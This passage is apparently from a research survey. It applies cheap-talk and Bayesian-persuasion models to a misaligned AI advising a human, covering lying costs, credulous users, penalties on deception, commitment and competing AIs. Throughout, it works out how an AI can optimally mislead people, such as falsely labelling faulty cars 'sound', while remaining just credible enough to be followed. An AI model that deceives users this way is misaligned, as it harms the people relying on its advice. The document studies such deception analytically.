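|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Faulty | 0, 1 | 0.8, −1 | 1, 0 |

Without the AI, the human inspects every car and gets 0.8. As before, honest labelling isn't an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the AI labels all sound cars and 3 in 28 faulty ones "sound". A car with that label is then sound with probability 0.8, so the human is indifferent between buying it outright and inspecting it, and does each half the time. The AI expects 0 from either label for a faulty car, so it is willing to use both.

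With an AI that lies about some faulty cars, the human's average payoff is 0.925, which is 0.125 higher than with no AI. With an AI that could not lie, the payoff would be 0.2 higher than with no AI.

### When lying has a cost

Lying often has a downside for the sender. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants the receiver to overestimate the state but faces a greater downside from larger lies. This downside could come from audits and fines, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. For an AI, it could come from training that penalises inaccurate statements.

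Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the state can be any number from 0 upwards. The AI names a number $m$, and its payoff is

$$-(a-\omega-b)^2-k(m-\omega)^2$$

where $k$ sets the cost of lying. In equilibrium, the AI exaggerates by an amount that starts at zero in state 0 and soon approaches $b/k$. At that point, raising $m$ slightly would raise the human's estimate by the same amount, and the gain would exactly cancel the extra cost of the lie.

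With $b=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, the AI exaggerates by about 0.2. If the true state is 5, it says 5.2, and a human who knows the equilibrium subtracts 0.2. The human therefore learns the exact state even though almost every statement the AI makes is false. If the AI truthfully said "5", the human would take it to mean 4.8.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes an executive who asked whether a lie that everyone knows about is really a lie. Here the lies mislead nobody, but the AI still loses 0.02 to the penalty for lying, in addition to the 0.01 it loses because the human spends less than the AI wants. The total penalty for lying is about $b^2/k$, so it grows as the penalty per lie, $k$, shrinks.

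In this example, the human learns everything however large the bias is, as long as lying has some cost. A cost of lying can therefore replace shared interests. This requires that the AI can always name a larger number. If the state has an upper limit, the AI cannot keep exaggerating near the top. Kartik finds that the AI then still sends a separate message for each low state, while high states share the highest messages. As the cost of lying grows, the AI's reports get close to the truth. As the cost shrinks towards zero, more states share a message and the exaggeration becomes extreme.

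### What happens to people who believe the AI

These results assume that the human knows how much the AI exaggerates. If the human instead believes every number, and the AI knows this, then in the original game without lying costs the AI names $\omega+b$ and the human chooses it, losing at most $b^2$. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.01, compared with 0.031 for a rational human in the best equilibrium.

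A human who believes everything the AI says can do better than one who is suspicious, because believing the AI amounts to letting it decide, and the AI's preferred choice is only slightly too high. In this game, believing the AI is also better than having no AI for any bias up to about 0.289. Kartik cites an earlier result by the economist Wouter Dessein that a decision-maker does better by delegating than by relying on cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is large. Kartik finds that a high enough cost of lying can reverse this result and make advice better than delegation.

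Believing the AI is much more dangerous when it expects most of its audience to be sceptical. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender addressing many receivers, a share $\alpha$ of whom believe whatever they hear, while the others work out the true state from the message. Lying is free, the state has no upper limit, and the sender cares only about the audience's average response. In equilibrium, the sender exaggerates by $b/\alpha$. The believers overshoot by that amount and the others respond correctly, so the average response is too high by $b$, which is what the sender wants.

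The table shows the losses for a bias of 0.1.

| Share who believe the AI | Exaggeration | Loss per believer | Average loss across the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Teaching some people to see through the AI protects them but increases the harm to those who still believe it. Halving the number of believers doubles the audience's total loss. Believers are worse off than with no AI once $b/\alpha$ exceeds the standard deviation of the prior, where $b$ is the AI's bias and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the audience who are believers. If $b$ is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4, for example, this happens when fewer than a quarter of the audience are believers.

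The exaggeration is the same if there is only one human, who is credulous with probability $\alpha$. However, the AI no longer gets what it wants, because a credulous human overshoots the AI's target and a rational one undershoots it. Kartik and colleagues point out that the human need not be credulous, as long as the AI thinks they might be. The AI then limits its exaggeration to avoid being believed too literally, which lets a rational human infer the exact state. Kartik and colleagues add that less informative equilibria can also exist when credulity is rare, though these depend on implausible responses to messages that the AI never sends.

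This gives a reason to reduce the AI's bias even if most users already allow for it. Kartik and colleagues make the same argument for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. In ordinary cheap talk, the bank would benefit from the separation and could adopt it voluntarily. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them, so protecting them may require regulation.

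### Penalties on lies and penalties on deception

If lying costs help, should a designer simply penalise false statements as heavily as possible? Bertomeu and Cheynel compare this with penalising deception, in a model where literal truth is an imperfect guide to what matters. For example, a candidate's ability is $s$, but the grades and credentials on their résumé suggest $s+x$, where $x$ is noise. A sender who knows both numbers makes a report $r$, and the receiver forms an estimate $P(r)$ of the candidate's ability. The sender's payoff is

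$$P(r)\;-\;\frac{c}{2}\,(r-s-x)^2\;-\;\frac{e}{2}\,\big(P(r)-s\big)^2$$

The sender wants a high estimate. The penalty $c$ applies to lies, meaning reports that differ from what the credentials literally show. The penalty $e$ applies to deception, meaning estimates that differ from what the sender knows. (In the full model, the sender's own knowledge of ability is also imperfect.)

A higher penalty on lies reduces exaggeration, but it also keeps the report closer to the credentials, including their noise, so the receiver learns less about ability. With no penalty on deception, the sender passes on all the noise, and raising the penalty on lies doesn't make the report more informative.

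A higher penalty on deception gives the sender a reason to leave noise out of its report, because noise makes the receiver's estimate wrong. The penalty doesn't discourage predictable exaggeration, because the receiver subtracts it. Exaggeration increases, because the receiver responds more strongly to a more informative report and the sender therefore gains more from each extra point of exaggeration.

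The table applies their formulas to a case where ability and noise both have a variance of 1. Without a report, the receiver's expected squared error would be 1.

| Penalty on lies | Penalty on deception | Average exaggeration | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
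| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 | 4.18 |

When the penalties on lies and deception are both 1, doubling the penalty on lies cuts exaggeration by more than half but increases the receiver's loss by more than a third. Doubling the penalty on deception instead almost halves the loss. Ranking these senders by how far their statements are from the literal truth would therefore give the wrong order for the receiver's loss.

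In the last row, a very small penalty on lies leads to almost complete information and enormous exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel caution against taking this limit literally, because a sender facing such large penalties would probably refuse to communicate. If the penalty on lies is zero, messages lose their link to the credentials and the game becomes ordinary cheap talk, in which messages reveal only an interval containing the truth. The sender's ideal estimate is then $1/e$ above the truth, where $e$ is the penalty on deception, so doubling that penalty halves the gap between the two sides' interests.

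Deception is also harder to penalise than lying. Penalising a lie only requires comparing the statement with the facts, whereas penalising deception requires knowing what the sender knew and what the receiver came to believe. Abdulhai and colleagues could do this in training because their buyer was a language model whose beliefs they could measure, which is harder with real users.

Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a high penalty on deception with some tolerance for lies. They also consider an extra penalty on reports that are both false and misleading, which reduces the punishment for harmless exaggeration. With the right combination, the sender reveals almost everything and incurs almost no penalty. Their results cover only equilibria in which the report and the receiver's estimate follow linear rules, and they leave open whether communication would be more efficient in other equilibria.

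## What changes when the AI commits to a policy of misinforming

In the used-car example, the seller can't credibly limit how often it mislabels faulty cars unless it can commit to a sending rule in advance, as Bayesian persuasion assumes. In the best-known example of such commitment, the sender gets the whole benefit, even though the rule is binding and public.

### The prosecutor and the judge

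Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Their payoffs match those of the seller and the buyer in the used-car example, with convictions in place of sales. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He is committed because he makes this decision before he knows the result, and the law requires him to report the result in full.

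Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is guilty with probability 1/2, which is just high enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

| Innocent defendants who look guilty | Judge convicts | Judge is right |
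|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0% | 70% |
| None | 30% | 100% |
| 2 in 7 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 in 7 | 60% | 70% |

With the prosecutor's preferred investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 of 100 defendants and correctly acquits 40. Acquitting everyone without any investigation would also give 70 correct verdicts.

The game isn't zero-sum, because a fully informative investigation would raise the judge's payoff from 0.7 to 1 and the prosecutor's from 0 to 0.3, compared with no investigation. But the prosecutor does even better by adding wrongful convictions, and he adds them until one more would make the judge ignore him. At that point the judge's payoff is back to 0.7.

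The gain is exactly zero because, by convention, the judge convicts when indifferent. If the judge convicted only when that was strictly better, the prosecutor would have to mislead slightly less often. If the prosecutor misled the judge for 42 per cent of innocent defendants instead of 3/7 (about 42.9 per cent), the judge would be right 70.6 per cent of the time.

### Finding the best policy on a graph

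Kamenica and Gentzkow turn the search for the best investigation into a search over the judge's beliefs. They call a set of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior, which, as noted earlier, is the only restriction on the beliefs that a sending rule can produce. Here the judge is certain of innocence 40 per cent of the time and undecided 60 per cent of the time:

$$0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$$

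Bayes' rule shows which investigation produces these beliefs. An innocent defendant must look guilty with probability $0.6\times 0.5/0.7 = 3/7$.

The prosecutor can therefore choose the judge's beliefs directly, subject only to this averaging rule. Let $\mu$ be the judge's probability of guilt. The prosecutor's payoff is a step function of $\mu$, equal to 0 when $\mu$ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If an investigation splits the judge's belief between two points on the graph of this function, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins them. His highest possible expected payoff is the height, also at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Economists call constructing this curve concavification.

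Here the curve equals $2\mu$ until $\mu = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3 it is 0.6, the conviction rate found above. At a prior of 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without an investigation, so the prosecutor could gain nothing from one.

The same kind of graph shows why the judge gains nothing. The judge's payoff is the same V-shaped function as the car buyer's, $V(\mu)=\max(\mu,1-\mu)$, which falls in a straight line until $\mu=0.5$ and then rises. Both beliefs that the prosecutor induces are on the falling line, so the judge's average payoff is on it too, at 0.7, the same as with no information. The judge would gain only if the prosecutor sometimes induced a belief above 0.5. The prosecutor has no reason to do so, because the judge already convicts at 0.5.

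Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a more general version of this for receivers with finitely many actions. For all but some exceptional payoffs, if the sender benefits from persuasion and an optimal message leaves every state possible, the receiver is indifferent between two actions after reading it. If the receiver strictly preferred one action, the sender could send that message in a few more unfavourable cases without changing the decision.

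A judge who could also commit would do better. Suppose the judge announces a standard $t$ of at least 0.5, and convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least $t$. The prosecutor then has to provide evidence that reaches $t$, and the judge is right with probability $1.3-0.3/t$. That is 80 per cent for a standard of 0.6 and 100 per cent for a standard of 1. But the judge would have to acquit some defendants who were probably guilty, so would be tempted to break the rule. Kazıklı and colleagues cite research on games in which the receiver moves first to draw out more information.

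### Which beliefs are worth inducing

Nobody can draw the graph when there are many states, but Kazıklı and colleagues solve the problem for a human who has to name the state and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 5 shows that the AI only needs to consider beliefs that spread probability evenly over some of the states and rule out the rest.

This is because the AI's expected payoff is linear in the human's belief across any region of beliefs that lead to the same answer. The AI therefore loses nothing by replacing a belief inside the region with a mixture of beliefs at its corners. It may gain, because at most corners the human is indifferent between several answers, and the model assumes the human then picks the one the AI prefers. For a human who names the state, the corners are exactly the even spreads.

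Algorithm 1 in the paper lists the even spreads and forms groups containing as many beliefs as there are states, leaving out any group in which one belief is a weighted combination of the others. For each group, it checks whether some set of probabilities makes the beliefs average to the prior. Among the groups that pass, it picks the one with the highest payoff for the AI.

There are three even spreads for two states, seven for three states and 1,023 for ten states. Ten of these 1,023 beliefs can be chosen in more than $10^{23}$ ways, so checking every combination is impractical. Kazıklı and colleagues note that earlier work solves the same problem much faster as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation. The list of beliefs is more useful for showing what the best policies look like.

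### With two states, misinformation is worth nothing

For two states, the list contains only certainty of one state, certainty of the other, and an even split. Corollary 1 in the paper says which policy is best for the AI when one state is likelier than the other:

- If the AI doesn't gain from the human's mistake in either state, it reveals everything.
- If it gains from a mistake in the less likely state, and at least as much as from one in the likelier state, it reveals nothing.
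- Otherwise it uses a misinformation policy.

The prosecutor uses a misinformation policy because he gains from mistakes about innocent defendants, the larger group, and loses from mistakes about guilty ones.

Every misinformation policy of this kind leaves the human at exactly $V_0$. This is a derivation from the corollary, not one of the paper's own theorems. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the likelier state. The policy always includes a message that leaves the human evenly split. The beliefs have to average to $\pi$, which is above 1/2, so the other message must make the human certain of the likelier state. Without advice, the human would name the likelier state. That answer is certainly right after one message and as good as the alternative after the other, so the human would do just as well by ignoring both:

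$$(2\pi-1)\times 1+2(1-\pi)\times\tfrac12=\pi=V_0$$

If the two states are equally likely, the human is already evenly split, and the AI either reveals everything or reveals nothing.

The derivation also requires that the human has only two possible actions. The earlier game had two states but three actions (two bets and a safe option), and a misinformation policy raised the human's payoff from 2 to 2.375.

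### With three states, the human can gain

Suppose states 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The human again has to name the state, and without advice would name state 0 and be right half the time. The AI (AI A) scores 1 if the human names state 1 when the state is 0 or 1, or names state 2 when the state is 2. Otherwise it scores 0.

If AI A couldn't randomise, its best policy would be to reveal everything, for a payoff of 0.5. Kazıklı and colleagues show that this is the best deterministic policy whenever the AI never prefers the human to name a likelier state instead of the true one (with a further condition for equally likely states). AI A meets this condition because, although it wants the human to name 1 in state 0, state 1 is less likely than state 0. If it sent the same message in both states, the human would name 0.

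When full revelation is the best deterministic policy, randomising helps the AI if and only if it helps for some pair of states (Theorem 6). The table lists the seven beliefs that AI A has to consider.

| Human's belief after the message | Human names | AI A's payoff | Probability under its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Certain of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
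| Even between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Even between 0 and 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Even between 1 and 2 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Even between all three | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

AI A gets a payoff of 1 when the human considers states 0 and 1 equally likely, but would average only 1/2 if it revealed each of them equally often, so it sometimes reports state 0 as state 1. The total probability of this misreport can be at most 0.3, because above that the human would respond to the report "1" by naming 0. When state 0 occurs, AI A therefore misreports it 60 per cent of the time, and its reports are otherwise accurate. Its payoff is 0.8, the highest any policy can give it.

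| State | Human is right without the AI | Human is right with AI A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The human is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, even though half of all "1" reports are false. The correct answers gained in state 1 only offset those lost in state 0, so the net gain comes entirely from state 2. AI A and the human want the same answer in both states 1 and 2, but AI A cancels the gain from state 1 by also reporting "1" in state 0, as often as it can without the human ignoring the report. It doesn't falsely report "2" in state 0, because it gains nothing when the human answers 2 there.

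AI A would also lose nothing by reporting the remaining cases of state 0 as state 2. The human would then be evenly split between 0 and 2. If the human named 2, AI A would still get 0.8, but the human would be right only half the time. The 70 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption that AI A at least slightly prefers the human to name 0 rather than 2 in state 0.

The human can be right 70 per cent of the time without AI A's commitment. In one equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, AI A says "2" in state 2 and "not 2" otherwise. After "not 2", the human names 0, which is right with probability 0.625. AI A has no reason to deviate in states 0 and 1, because falsely claiming "2" wouldn't help it. The human is right in states 0 and 2, which have a combined probability of 0.7.

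No cheap-talk equilibrium is better for the human. If some message led the human to name 1, AI A would also send it in state 0, and state 0 is too common for the human to keep naming 1. Commitment therefore raises AI A's payoff from 0.2 to 0.8 and doesn't change the human's.

### Would a ban on randomising help?

In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) consider a prosecutor who can commit to an investigation, but only a deterministic one. His best choice is to reveal everything, so he gets convictions in 30 per cent of cases and the judge always gives the right verdict. The same restriction on AI A would raise the human's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent.

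Banning misinformation policies may not always help, because other AIs respond to such a ban in less helpful ways. Theorem 7 covers AIs whose best deterministic policy is silence. Randomising helps such an AI if and only if, at one of the even spreads, it prefers the human's answer to the one the human would give without advice. Theorem 8 covers AIs that would group some states together and reveal only the group. Randomising helps them if they gain by mixing states within a group or from different groups.

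The table adds an example of each, AI B and AI C, with illustrative payoffs and the same prior as before. The no-commitment row gives the human's accuracy in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

| | AI A | AI B | AI C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 if the human | names 1 in state 0 or 1, or 2 in state 2 | names 0 in any state | names 0 in state 0 or 1, or 2 in state 2 |
| Scores 3 if the human | n/a | names 2 in state 1 | names 1 in state 0 |
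| Best deterministic policy | reveal everything | say nothing | reveal only whether the state is 2 |
| Human's accuracy without commitment | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| With commitment but no randomising | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| With commitment and randomising | 70% | 70% | 70% |

AI B generally does best when the human names 0, but its payoff is highest when the human names 2 in state 1. State 1 is more common than state 2, so if AI B always sent the same message in both, the human would name 1. If AI B can randomise, it sends that message whenever the state is 2 and in two thirds of the cases where the state is 1. A human who receives the message then considers the two states equally likely and names 2. This raises AI B's payoff from 1 to 1.2 and the human's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent, because the human gets state 2 right without losing any correct answers in state 0.

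The human gains from AI B only if it can commit to a policy of misinforming. A ban on randomising would make AI B stay silent. Without commitment, the human would be just as badly off, because AI B prefers that the human name 0 in state 2 and so wouldn't send the message that identifies that state.

Kamenica and Lin prove that, for almost all payoffs, the AI gains from commitment if and only if a committed AI gains from randomising. For one direction, suppose a deterministic policy is the best that a committed AI can do. In every state, the AI must then like the human's action at least as much as any other action that the policy leads to. If it preferred another of these actions in some state, it could raise its payoff by sending the corresponding message slightly more often in that state, without changing the human's responses. The AI therefore has no reason to deviate from the policy, so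 the same policy works without commitment, as cheap talk.

They also calculate that commitment makes no difference for about a quarter of all possible payoffs with two actions and many states, and for about 1 in 27 with three actions. In most games, then, an AI that can commit will do better by treating identical cases differently.

The AI may be able to get the effect of randomising without a random number generator. In one application, a school grades students who have some attributes that matter to employers and some that don't. If the school benefits from committing to a grading policy, it prefers to give different grades to students who are the same in every relevant respect. An AI could likewise call a faulty car "sound" whenever its registration number ended in certain digits. It would always give the same answer about the same car, but a buyer who saw only the label would be in the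 same position as if the AI had randomised. An effective ban on randomising would therefore have to cover arbitrary distinctions like this too.

### Whether a deployed model commits

These results apply only to AI systems that can commit to a policy, and researchers disagree about whether language models do. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that Bayesian persuasion describes these models better than cheap talk does. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate highly. On this view, the training produces a fixed policy for generating persuasive messages. Yachbes and Tardos also assume that a misaligned AI commits to a signalling scheme and that the human knows the scheme.

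The assumption that an AI can commit to a policy has some basis. Once a developer has finished training a model, its weights determine how likely it is to give each reply to a given input. This policy stays the same across users, and outsiders can sample the model's replies as often as needed. Kamenica and Gentzkow list human institutions that provide similar commitment, such as medical journals that require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, and schools that apply their grading policies to every student. A developer that published a fixed version of a model and let outsiders test it would be in a similar position.

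*Truthful AI Advisors* takes the opposite view and uses cheap talk as its benchmark. It argues that language models give advice after seeing the relevant input and can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. A user typically sees one reply, not the probabilities behind it, and the company running the model can replace it or change its hidden instructions without telling the user.

The disagreement is partly about what commitment means. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) distinguishes a policy the receiver can't see from a policy nobody fully enforces. Fixed weights help enforce a policy but don't show the user what it is. Visibility and enforcement both matter in the prosecutor example, since he stops at three in seven only because the judge would notice a higher rate and stop convicting.

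The argument from training has a weakness. Suppose a developer rewards a model for every sale, and the people it advises during training believe every label. Nothing in this process would stop the model from labelling more than three in seven faulty cars "sound". It would tend towards labelling every car "sound", and the developer would then fix that policy in place. To get the policy that Bayesian persuasion predicts, the developer would have to train the model with people who knew its error rate and adjusted their trust as it changed.

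In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a language model announces its policy by explaining its signalling scheme, during the conversation, to the person it is trying to persuade. The explanation tells the listener what the policy is supposed to be. But the model could give the same explanation just as easily if it were false, so a listener who can't check it has no more reason to believe it than anything else the model says.

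*Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) also starts from the difficulty of monitoring a sender. It proposes considering only policies that never require the sender to send a message that leaves it worse off than disclosing nothing. The sender is more likely to follow such a policy, but it may still deviate. The prosecutor's policy meets this condition because disclosing nothing gets him no convictions, but he would still gain by making every innocent defendant look guilty.

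Commitment can also be partial, as when people can observe how often a sender uses each message but not how it chooses them. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by changing it in a way that keeps these frequencies the same. For a used-car AI that scores 1 for every sale, every policy is credible. If it has promised to label 60 cars in 100 "sound", it sells 60 cars whichever ones it labels, so it can't gain by switching them. Users who could see only the share of "sound" labels could still hold it to its policy of three in seven.

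In Lin and Liu's version of the example, the seller also values any sound cars that remain unsold. Under the promised policy, 30 sound and 30 faulty cars in every 100 get the label "sound". The seller can secretly give that label to 60 faulty cars instead and keep all 30 sound ones. Buyers still see 60 "sound" labels, but those who trust the labels make the right decision on only 10 of the 100 cars. Lin and Liu show that no useful information is credible in this game, so buyers who understand the seller's incentives buy nothing.

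The result reverses if the sender benefits when the receiver chooses well. Lin and Liu give the example of a school that wants employers to hire all of its students but benefits more when they hire strong ones. Passing weak students in place of an equal number of strong ones would hurt the school, so employers can believe its promised policy even though they see only the distribution of grades.

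## How much a human can gain from one misaligned AI, or from several

A committed AI that misinforms does not help the human when there are two states and two actions, but it can help when there are three states. For example, AI A raised the human's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent. Yachbes and Tardos ask how large such a gain can be.

In their model, the state is a string of $n$ bits. The human scores 1 for every bit guessed correctly, and the AI scores 1 for every bit the human guesses to be 1. This is the used-car example with $n$ cars instead of one. A 1 stands for a sound car, guessing 1 means buying, and the AI scores 1 per sale. As in the prosecutor example, the AI commits to a known rule and the human buys when indifferent.

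Let $H$ be the human's expected payoff when the AI uses a rule that is optimal for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$H \le \frac{n+V_0}{2}$$

An honest AI would raise the human's payoff from $V_0$ to $n$, so this AI can provide at most half of that gain.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The proof first shows that sales hurt the human, and then that the AI can always make a fairly large number of them.

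For any single car, add the human's score to the AI's. If the human buys a sound car, the total is 2. If the car is faulty, the total is 1 whether the human buys it or not. If the human declines a sound car, the total is 0. So the total is never more than 2 for a sound car or 1 for a faulty one. Let $p_i$ be the prior probability that car $i$ is sound, and $A$ the AI's expected number of sales. Adding up over all the cars gives

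$$H + A \le n + \sum_i p_i$$

The more cars the AI can sell, the lower this ceiling on $H$ becomes.

Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can sell a fair number of cars by giving it a simple rule. The AI takes the true list of which cars are sound, draws a second list at random from the prior, and shows the human both without indicating which is real. Both lists come from the same distribution, so the human considers them equally likely to be true. If a car is sound on at least one list, the human believes it is sound with probability at least 1/2 and buys it. For car $i$, this happens with probability $1-(1-p_i)^2 = 2p_i-p_i^2$.

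The AI's best rule must sell at least as many cars as this one, so

$$H \;\le\; n+\sum_i p_i-\sum_i(2p_i-p_i^2) \;=\; n-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The larger of $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ is at least 1/2, so their product is at least half the smaller. The smaller is the probability that a human without advice gets car $i$ wrong, and these probabilities add up to $n-V_0$. The human therefore gets at most $n-(n-V_0)/2$, which equals $(n+V_0)/2$.

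A human who knows only the prior gets each car right at least half the time, so $V_0$ is at least $n/2$, which means $n \le 2V_0$. Substituting this into the ceiling gives $H \le \tfrac32 V_0$, so the AI can't raise the human's payoff by more than 50 per cent.

It can't quite reach 50 per cent either. That would require $V_0 = n/2$, which means every car is sound with probability exactly 1/2. The AI could then sell all of them by saying nothing, and the human would gain nothing.

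The most a human can gain from one misaligned AI depends on that AI's goal. In the earlier betting game, advice raised the human's accuracy from 1/3 to 0.9, but the human being right usually served that AI's goal.

### Why independent bits give no gain

Suppose there are ten cars, each independently sound with probability 0.3. The human's payoff is 7 without advice and still 7 with the AI, although the ceiling is 8.5.

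The AI can treat each car as a separate case and use the prosecutor's policy on it. The human then buys each car with probability 0.6, which gives six sales on average. No rule can sell more cars, because a car with $p_i$ below 1/2 sells with probability at most $2p_i$, the same limit as on the prosecutor's convictions. With six sales, the first inequality gives $H \le 10+3-6 = 7$.

In general, let $M$ be the sum of these limits, counting 1 for any car with $p_i$ of at least 1/2. Then

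$$H \le V_0 + (M - A)$$

The human can gain only if the AI falls short of $M$. When the cars are independent, it never does.

When the cars' conditions are correlated, a message about one car also changes the human's beliefs about the others. To reach $M$, the AI must leave the human exactly undecided about every initially doubtful car it sells, and certain that every initially doubtful car it doesn't sell is faulty. It may be impossible to do this for all the cars at once.

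Correlation doesn't guarantee a gain, though. If the ten cars are either all sound, with probability 0.3, or all faulty, they are equivalent to a single car with ten times the stakes. The prosecutor's policy again produces six sales on average, and the human again gets 7.

Yachbes and Tardos point out that their game also describes $n$ people who each decide on one car and all read the same message. If the AI could write to each person privately, it could use the single-car policy on each of them, however correlated the cars were. It would sell $M$ cars, and the group as a whole would gain nothing. The gain in the one-human game therefore depends on one message having to serve several decisions.

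The human can gain only a little when the cars are close to independent. Suppose every possible list of sound cars has at least $1-\eta$ times the probability it would have if the cars were independent. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human's gain is at most $\eta M$. For ten cars with $p_i = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is 0.6 of a correct decision.

### An example with six bits

Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six bits for which the human can gain about 26 per cent. Only six strings are possible: 010111 with probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 with probability 0.2 each, and 100011, 100101 and 100110 with probability 0.1 each. In terms of cars, 010111 means that cars 2, 4, 5 and 6 are sound.

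Car 3 is sound with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.5, so $V_0 = 5\times0.5+0.6 = 3.1$. The AI's rule uses four messages, each of which leaves the human with two equally likely strings.

| The two strings left possible | Probability of the message | Cars the human buys | Sales | Average correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100101, 100110 | 0.2 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 5 |
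| 001000, 010111 | 0.4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100011, 111000 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 010111, 111000 | 0.2 | all six | 6 | 3.5 |

The AI averages 5 sales and the human averages 3.9 correct decisions, which is 39/31 times the payoff without advice. The human gains from messages such as the first, which makes the human certain that cars 1 and 4 are sound, although a probability of 1/2 would have been enough to sell them.

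To show that no rule sells more than 5 cars on average, Yachbes and Tardos assign a value of 6 to the strings 010111 and 111000 and a value of 4 to the others. They choose these values so that, after any message, the human buys at most as many cars as the average value of the strings still possible, weighted by their probabilities. Under the prior, the average value is 5.

But the AI can also sell 5 cars by saying nothing. Without advice, the human is indifferent about buying each car except car 3, and the model assumes that an indifferent human buys. The human's payoff is then 3.1. The AI has no reason to prefer the rule that gives the human 3.9. By mixing the two rules, it could give the human any payoff between 3.1 and 3.9.

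Yachbes and Tardos define the human's payoff using the rule that is best for the human among those optimal for the AI. Both $(n+V_0)/2$ and 39/31 therefore describe the human's best case, and a real AI might choose a different optimal rule. Even for this best case, the highest possible ratio is unknown, though it is at least 39/31 (about 1.26) and at most 3/2.

### Several AIs with different biases

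A human who can gain so little from one misaligned AI could consult several. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) shows that a human can learn as much from several misaligned AIs as from one perfectly aligned AI, provided that the misaligned AIs' biases roughly cancel out.

In the model, all the AIs have the same information, and each commits to a rule for conducting its conversation with the human. The human knows the rules, questions the AIs separately and then acts. Each AI cares only about what the human does, not about whose advice the human followed.

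Let $u_i$ be the payoff function of AI $i$. The condition is that some weighted average of these functions comes close to the human's own. Formally, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every state and action

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,u_i(\theta,a)+c-u_H(\theta,a)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the AIs' payoff functions. The human's function must lie in or near this hull, up to a constant, but no single AI's function needs to be close to the human's.

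Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores the same as the judge after a conviction and 0 after an acquittal, while the defence attorney scores the same as the judge after an acquittal and 0 after a conviction. Each wants one particular verdict, but their two scores always add up to the judge's. (The weights here are 1 and 1 rather than 1/2 and 1/2, which only changes the scale.)

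| What the judge learns | Prosecutor | Defence attorney | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| What each would reveal if the other didn't exist | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Everything | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

In the second row, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the prior alone. The defence attorney makes half of the guilty defendants look innocent, which is just few enough for the judge to acquit everyone who looks innocent. When each adviser ignores the other, the judge still gets only 5/3, the same as with no advice, even though the two advisers have opposite biases.

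The second row isn't an equilibrium once the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor could raise his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing everything. The same reasoning rules out any outcome that gives the judge less than 2. In any such outcome, the lawyers' payoffs would add up to less than 2, so at least one of them would get less than he would under full disclosure. Either lawyer can bring about full disclosure alone, and the other can't undo it.

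The general proof works in the same way. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. If that rule tells the human the best action, the human does the same thing whichever AI switches, so we can average the AIs' gains and losses using the weights $w_i$. This average is within $2\varepsilon$ of the human's gain. In every equilibrium, the human therefore gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide.

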